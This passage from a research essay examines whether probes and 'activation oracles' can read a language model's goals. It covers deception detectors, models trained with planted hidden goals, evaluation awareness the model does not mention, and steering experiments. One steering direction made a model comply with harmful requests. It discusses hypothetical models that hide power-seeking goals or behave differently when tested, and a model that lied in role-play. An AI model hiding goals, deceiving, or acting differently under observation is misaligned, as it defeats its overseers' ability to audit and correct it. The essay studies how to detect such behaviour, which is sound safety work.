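The experiment on Gemma is the strongest evidence that labels based on choices can help find information a model uses. The researchers chose the range of intervention strengths they report after seeing the results, but a random direction of the same size had no effect. The intervention worked best at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32. The information may therefore be easiest to read at a later layer than the one where it has the most influence.

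The failure of single-layer changes in GPT-OSS-20B is harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues tested only mazes in which the change should have reversed the agent's decision, and they tried three layers and several sets of tokens. They suggest that the information is spread over many layers, so the model can recover it from the others when one is altered.

Their success with all layers at once provides little extra evidence that the model represents a goal. If we replace every layer's activations at the tokens that describe the maze, we more or less give the model a different maze to read. Replacing them at the last token before the move copies the final layer, from which the model calculates its answer. Either change would work on a model that had no representation of a goal. They also copied activations between mazes with the same best move. The model's move stayed the same in all 144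 runs, so the copying itself did not disrupt the model.

In the cheese network, raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. Raising one activation in each of the 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. A decoder limited to these channels could therefore miss some of what drives the behaviour, even if the label "cheese" is correct.

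Mini and colleagues also subtracted the "cheese direction", the difference that the cheese makes to the activations. The network then mostly behaved as if there were no cheese, but adding the direction did not make it seek the cheese more. Similarly, they could strengthen its tendency to go to the corner but could not weaken it by reversing the change. If these directions measured how strongly the network pursued the cheese or the corner, we would expect both adding and subtracting them to affect its behaviour. Subtracting the cheese direction may just stop the network from detecting the cheese.

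Changing activations can also affect more than the behaviour that supplied the labels. Gilg and colleagues found a direction from choices between tasks. Adding it to the activations made the model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse, and made it less likely to point out ethical problems in long documents.

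## How can one test whether the decoder reads a goal and not something correlated with it?

Comparing a decoder's output with behavioural labels on new activations can score a decoder that misses hidden goals above one that reads every goal correctly. Suppose 1,000 models all behave as if they want to do their users' work, but 20 of them do it only to gain access to more computers. All 1,000 get the behavioural label "do the user's work". A decoder that always outputs this label agrees with the labels 100 per cent of the time, while a decoder that reads every model's goal correctly agrees only 98 per cent of the time, because the 20 hidden goals it detects are counted as errors.

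Testing a decoder by its agreement with behaviour is circular, because the decoder can at best reproduce the behavioural score. It might do this more efficiently, or before the model acts, which would be useful, but it could never show that the score was wrong.

A defender of the proposal might reply that the decoder could learn from cases where behaviour reveals the goal and then recognise the same goal where behaviour does not reveal it, so it wouldn't need labels for hidden goals. For example, a decoder trained on models that openly take passwords might also detect the goal in a model that leaves a password alone because the situation looks like a test.

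This reply assumes that the labels are right whenever behaviour seems to reveal the goal, and that a model represents the goal in much the same way whether or not it openly acts on it. It also assumes that the decoder has learned to detect the goal itself. If the training activations all came from models about to open a password file, the decoder may instead have learned to detect the plan to open the file, which is absent in a model that leaves the file alone.

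We can test part of this in a maze. Suppose a long corridor forks at the end, with the exit down one branch and the key down the other. We train the decoder on activations from the fork and test it on activations from the corridor, where the agent makes the same moves whichever goal it has. We then check the decoder's predictions against the agent's later turn at the fork. If they match, the decoder can generalise to forward passes in which behaviour does not yet reveal the goal. But the agent in the corridor is not concealing its goal, and a model that does so might represent the goal differently.

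### The labelling problem for deception detectors

Researchers who build deception detectors have the same difficulty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we lack examples we can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They object that nobody can currently check whether detectors trained on simple cases generalise, and that a developer would want evidence that a detector works before pausing a deployment because of its output. They don't claim that these detectors will fail to generalise.

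The label "deceptive" depends on what the model believes and wants. If we know two of belief, desire and action, we can often infer the third. Biologists can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain.

Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably following a learned rule rather than trying to make Alice believe something false.

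Role-play makes labelling harder still. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and has an incentive to hide a breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and steady gaze, as if writing fiction. Asking it to stop role-playing almost always made it drop personas like this one. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, getting it to drop the claim was very difficult. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake and not a lie.

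The model's written reasoning provides clear labels when it includes explicit intentions. However, every example labelled deceptive would then contain text about deceiving someone. A decoder could learn to detect that text, and any deception in the training set that the reasoning doesn't mention would be labelled "honest".

### Correlates and their controls

A decoder can also predict correct labels without detecting a goal, by using something that happens to vary with the goal.

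| Correlate | How it could predict the label | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Prompts that mention a key usually lead to key-seeking | Compare runs of the same prompt that ended differently |
| Task type | The agent seeks the key mostly in small mazes | Include every goal in every type of environment, and test on types left out of training |
| Model identity | All activations from one model have the same label | Test on models left out of training |
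| Skill | Agents that seek the exit are better at reaching their target | Include equally many successful and unsuccessful agents for each goal |
| Next action | The label was calculated from the action | Balance the actions within each goal, and record activations well before the action |

Runs of the same prompt make the closest matched pairs. Suppose the agent goes to the exit in 12 of 20 runs of one maze and to the key in the other 8. Pairing each exit run with each key run gives 96 pairs. If the decoder gives the key run the higher "key" score in 72 of them, its AUC (area under the curve) is 72/96 = 0.75. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect decoder would get 1. The prompt's wording cannot explain an AUC above 0.5, because it is the same in every run. The test works only after the runs have started to differ, because activations from the prompt itself are identical in all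 20 runs and no decoder could do better than 0.5 on them.

A probe can output only the goals on its list, so testing on new goals requires a different kind of decoder. We could train a decoder to take an activation and a description of a candidate goal, and output whether the agent is pursuing that goal. We could leave all the coin examples out of training and test the decoder on them.

Training a decoder on random labels can show how much it is able to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predicted whether each word in a sentence was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random type, so "dog" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy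 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on an early language model, ELMo | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what the activations contain. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or units during training to discourage memorisation, did not reliably improve selectivity.

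We could give each maze a random label, train the decoder on some runs and test it on other runs of the same mazes. If it scored 85 per cent with random labels and 88 per cent with the real ones, it might mostly be recognising mazes. We could also shuffle the real labels among runs of the same maze. A decoder trained on the shuffled labels can still learn which mazes tend to produce key-seeking, but not which runs do, so if it does better with the real labels, the improvement must come from differences between runs.

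*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both controls on activations from different positions in a model's reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying an activation into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. Position is not the full explanation, because all 50 probes at the main layers did better than versions with labels shuffled within each position, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

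These controls are harder to interpret when the decoder is itself a language model. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), such a decoder scored 74 per cent on randomly assigned word types, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. The paper questions whether random labels test the decoder alone. Activations contain the identity of each word, and a random label is a function of that identity, so a decoder can learn the label from information in the activations. For large decoders, testing on new prompts is more useful, because labels memorised for old prompts do not help.

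Finally, we need a text-only baseline, such as a language model trained on the same labels and given all the text up to the token where we recorded the activation. If it does as well as the decoder, the decoder adds nothing for monitoring. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends checking in advance that a test can be solved from the activations and is hard for a text-only monitor. The paper adds that a decoder that only matches the text baseline could still show whether a particular activation contains certain information.

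### Models with a planted goal

To avoid circularity, we need labels that don't come from behaviour. One way to get them is to train a model to pursue a known goal and hide it. Karvonen and colleagues credit Marks and colleagues (2025) with introducing auditing games, in which researchers test whether a tool can uncover something a model learned in training but won't reveal under ordinary prompting. A decoder trained on behavioural labels passes this test if it finds the planted goal even though the model's behaviour points to a different one.

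It is hard to know whether a model has the goal it was trained to have. Smith and colleagues initially hoped that fine-tuning would solve the labelling problem, but concluded that it mostly replaces it with the problem of checking what the model learned. Training a model on examples of a behaviour may produce only a reflex, like the wrong answers to Alice. Another method trains the model on invented documents that describe a world in which some claim is true. This only sometimes makes the model believe the claim, and is less likely to work if the claim is implausible. To check whether either method has worked, researchers have to use the same tests they would use on any other model.

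This check is harder when a model hides a belief, because asking the model no longer reveals it. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that also affect other behaviour, as with the models that adapted their answers to the user's gender but denied knowing it. Testing a planted goal would similarly require a situation in which the model still acts on it.

A model may represent a planted goal, even a genuine one, differently from a goal it acquired in ordinary training. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an experiment that added a very weak "pirate" direction to a model's activations. A decoder detected this change before it was visible in the model's text. The post notes that fine-tuning may have a similar effect by adding a strong constant shift to the activations. A decoder could then do very well on planted goals by detecting that shift.

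We could test whether a decoder reads goals or traces of the training method by planting the same goals in several ways, for example with invented documents, demonstrations and rewards. If the decoder found 90 per cent of the goals planted with documents and demonstrations but only 30 per cent of those planted with rewards, it would probably be detecting traces of the training method. High accuracy on all three would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the decoder can read goals that weren't planted.

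### Activation Oracles

Karvonen and colleagues' language-model decoders, called Activation Oracles, avoid behavioural labels altogether. Their million or so training examples are of three kinds:

- The oracle answers questions about the model's standing instructions, such as what tone they ask for. The label comes from the instructions.
- It answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. The labels come from existing datasets.
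- It predicts up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded activations. The label is the text itself, so researchers can make as many of these examples as they like. They make up about 600,000 of the million.

The researchers trained the oracles only on activations from the original model, then tested them on fine-tuned copies with hidden knowledge. An oracle found some of the secret words in the Taboo models and identified secret instructions 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier technique that used the model's internals. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best methods that used only the model's text. The researchers also taught models facts about 100 invented people, gave the models only a person's name, and asked the oracles about the facts. The oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time,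 compared with 5 per cent for the same decoders without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent.

Training on nearby tokens also makes oracles good at reconstructing text, and an answer based on reconstructed text can look like a reading of the model's state. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tests this with puzzles that are either complete or missing a key fact. The researchers made the model process the same words with both kinds of puzzle, so only the earlier context differed. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing. It also reported missing information for 59 per cent of the passages from complete puzzles.

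In another test, the model changed its answer to suit the user without mentioning the user's opinion in its reasoning. The oracle's AUC for detecting this was about 0.55 at most positions and 0.60 with the model's whole response. A probe reached 0.77 on the same activations, but the researchers used only 20 prompts and tested the probe on its own training data. The oracle did better when it could choose from four explanations of why the model had changed course in its reasoning. It chose correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a language model reading the same tokens, but this is a difference of only three answers out of 15.

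An oracle is a copy of a language model, so it may also give a correct answer without reading it from the activations. In tests on politically sensitive facts that Chinese models lie about, the oracle did at least as well without activations as with them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that training on text the model generated itself, with questions that the nearby text does not answer, modestly reduced vagueness and invented answers.

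#### Confidence

Oracles usually answer even when they are likely to be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways to measure the confidence of four oracles on Taboo models, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. The oracles' own ratings of their confidence, from 0 to 100, were almost useless for separating right from wrong answers (AUC between 0.40 and 0.53), and differed from actual accuracy by 56 to 78 percentage points on average.

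Scoring each of the 20 possible secret words directly worked best. Accuracy rose from 22–43 per cent to 53–65 per cent, and the AUC of the confidence scores was at least 0.92 for every oracle. Many of the wrong free-text answers were general words such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the right word.

This would suit a decoder choosing between the exit and the key, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of answers. For such cases, Torrielli and colleagues recommend asking the oracle the same question twenty times and using the share of matching answers as its confidence. At the default setting, this gave AUCs between 0.72 and 0.89.

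#### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle reads a fine-tuned model worse if it trains on that model's activations. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words, and then trained oracles on the activations of different copies. The results below are for models fine-tuned only on the word game.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Secret words named exactly |
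|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse requests for the secret word. In a model with two secret words, an oracle failed mainly on the word that was also in the model it was trained on.

The oracle probably learned to ignore the secret because it was present in every training activation but never helped answer a training question. This is a problem for auditing a model that has always had the same hidden goal, because there may be no version without the goal to train the oracle on.

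The oracle still had the information. A probe could identify the word from the oracle's own activations, and removing the oracle's fine-tuning from some of its middle layers made the right word more probable again. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that their probes on the word-game models are weaker evidence, because activations from the same models appeared in both training and test data. Those probes may have identified the model instead of the word.

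#### Recognising an evaluation without mentioning it

Unlike a secret word, which stays the same in every conversation, a goal may be active in one conversation and not in the next. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) produced labels for single responses by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises that it is being evaluated, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tested whether decoders built on the original model, which did not use the symbol this way, could predict the symbol from earlier activations.

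| Decoder | Median AUC of the best version on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Linear probe (best of 10) | 0.66 |
| Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words (best of 22) | 0.72 |
| Activation Oracle (best of 18) | 0.63 |
| The oracle's language model without its oracle training (best of 18) | 0.58 |

Choosing the best of many versions slightly inflates these figures. On one benchmark, none of the first three decoders was clearly better than chance. Another benchmark, BBH, shows why a text baseline is necessary. The first word of its prompts, either "Answer" or "Make", was enough to predict the symbol with an AUC of 0.97.

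The symbol may also be an imperfect label. It almost disappeared when the prompt told the model it was not being evaluated, which supports the intended meaning. But without such a statement, it appeared mainly with questions that looked like exam questions, and slightly less often with prompts that had made the original model suspect a safety evaluation. A decoder that detected those suspicions would do badly on this test.

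### Behavioural scores as a test

Oracles do not train on behavioural labels, so behaviour can provide independent evidence of their accuracy. We could record activations before the agent moves in 200 situations where pursuing the exit and pursuing the key require different moves, ask the oracle which one the agent is pursuing, and compare its answers with the agent's moves.

The agent sometimes slips, so a perfect oracle would not agree with every move. If the two agree in a share A of situations and the agent moves against its goal with probability e, the same correction as for sampled continuations gives the probability r that the oracle is right:

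r = (A − e) / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.1 and agreement in 74 per cent of situations, r is 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.04. The oracle would be right in about three in ten of the disagreements, so it is worth sampling more continuations from those points before counting the disagreements as oracle errors. The formula assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, so the estimate will be wrong if the agent and the oracle both make more errors in large mazes.

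When a model may be behaving strategically, its behavioural score can't establish whether the oracle is right. If the oracle outputs "wants access" for a model that leaves a password alone, for example, the disagreement is a reason to investigate. A researcher should therefore use agreement with the score to measure the oracle's accuracy only where there is independent reason to think that behaviour reveals the goal.

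Behavioural scores can also become training labels by accident. If we train 50 oracles and keep the one that agrees best with the scores, we also select for agreement with the scores' mistakes. We should choose between oracles using other tests, or at least set aside some goals and models for the final comparison.

### Changing the decoded direction

A decoder could pass all these tests by reading something that accompanies the goal without affecting the agent's choices. To find out whether the model uses what the decoder reads, we can change it and measure the effect. For a linear probe with weights w, this means replacing the activation h with

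h′ = h + αw

where α sets the size of the change. If w is the direction for "heading for the key", adding it should send the agent towards the key when the key and the exit lie in different directions. When both lie the same way, the agent's move should stay the same.

| What the direction represents | Key left, exit right | Key right, exit left | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the key | More moves left | More moves right | No change |
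| Moving left | More moves left | More moves left | More moves left |
| Nothing relevant, but the change disrupts the model | More mistakes | More mistakes | More mistakes |

The first column alone could not distinguish a goal from a preference for moving left. We should also add random directions of the same size, and fix α before looking at the results. Suppose adding the direction raises the share of moves towards the key from 20 to 70 per cent on both sides, 95 per cent of moves are still correct when the goals agree, and random directions change none of these figures by more than a few points. Then the direction probably represents the goal or something closely tied to it, such as how strongly the model responds to seeing a key.

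A direction can steer a model's behaviour but predict it poorly. Donnelly and colleagues tested a direction calculated from the difference between prompts that described an evaluation and prompts that described ordinary use. On a benchmark of prompts containing evaluation cues, adding the direction raised the share of responses with the § symbol from 5 to 46 per cent, and subtracting it reduced the share to zero. But the same direction predicted the symbol on that benchmark with an AUC of only 0.44, no better than guessing. They had steered six layers at once, which may have pushed the activations further than they ever move in ordinary use. A decoder has to read variation that occurs naturally, so it needs to be tested on prediction as well as steering.

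A failed intervention is also ambiguous. The model may hold the same information in other layers, as the maze agent apparently did, or the decoder may be reading a by-product of the goal. Repeating the intervention at several layers and tokens can help distinguish between these explanations.

We can derive a direction from an oracle's answers, even though an oracle has no list of weights to add. We average the activations for which it answers "key" and subtract the average of those from matched mazes for which it answers "exit". If adding this difference to the agent's activations moves the agent towards the key in new diverging mazes, the oracle's answers track something the agent uses.

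Decoding and intervention could both fail even if the behavioural label is correct. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Predicting this could help an opponent, but the program might find each attack by searching through possible moves, without representing discovered attacks in general. If a language model's goal were a pattern of this kind, there would be no single direction for a decoder to read or an experimenter to change.
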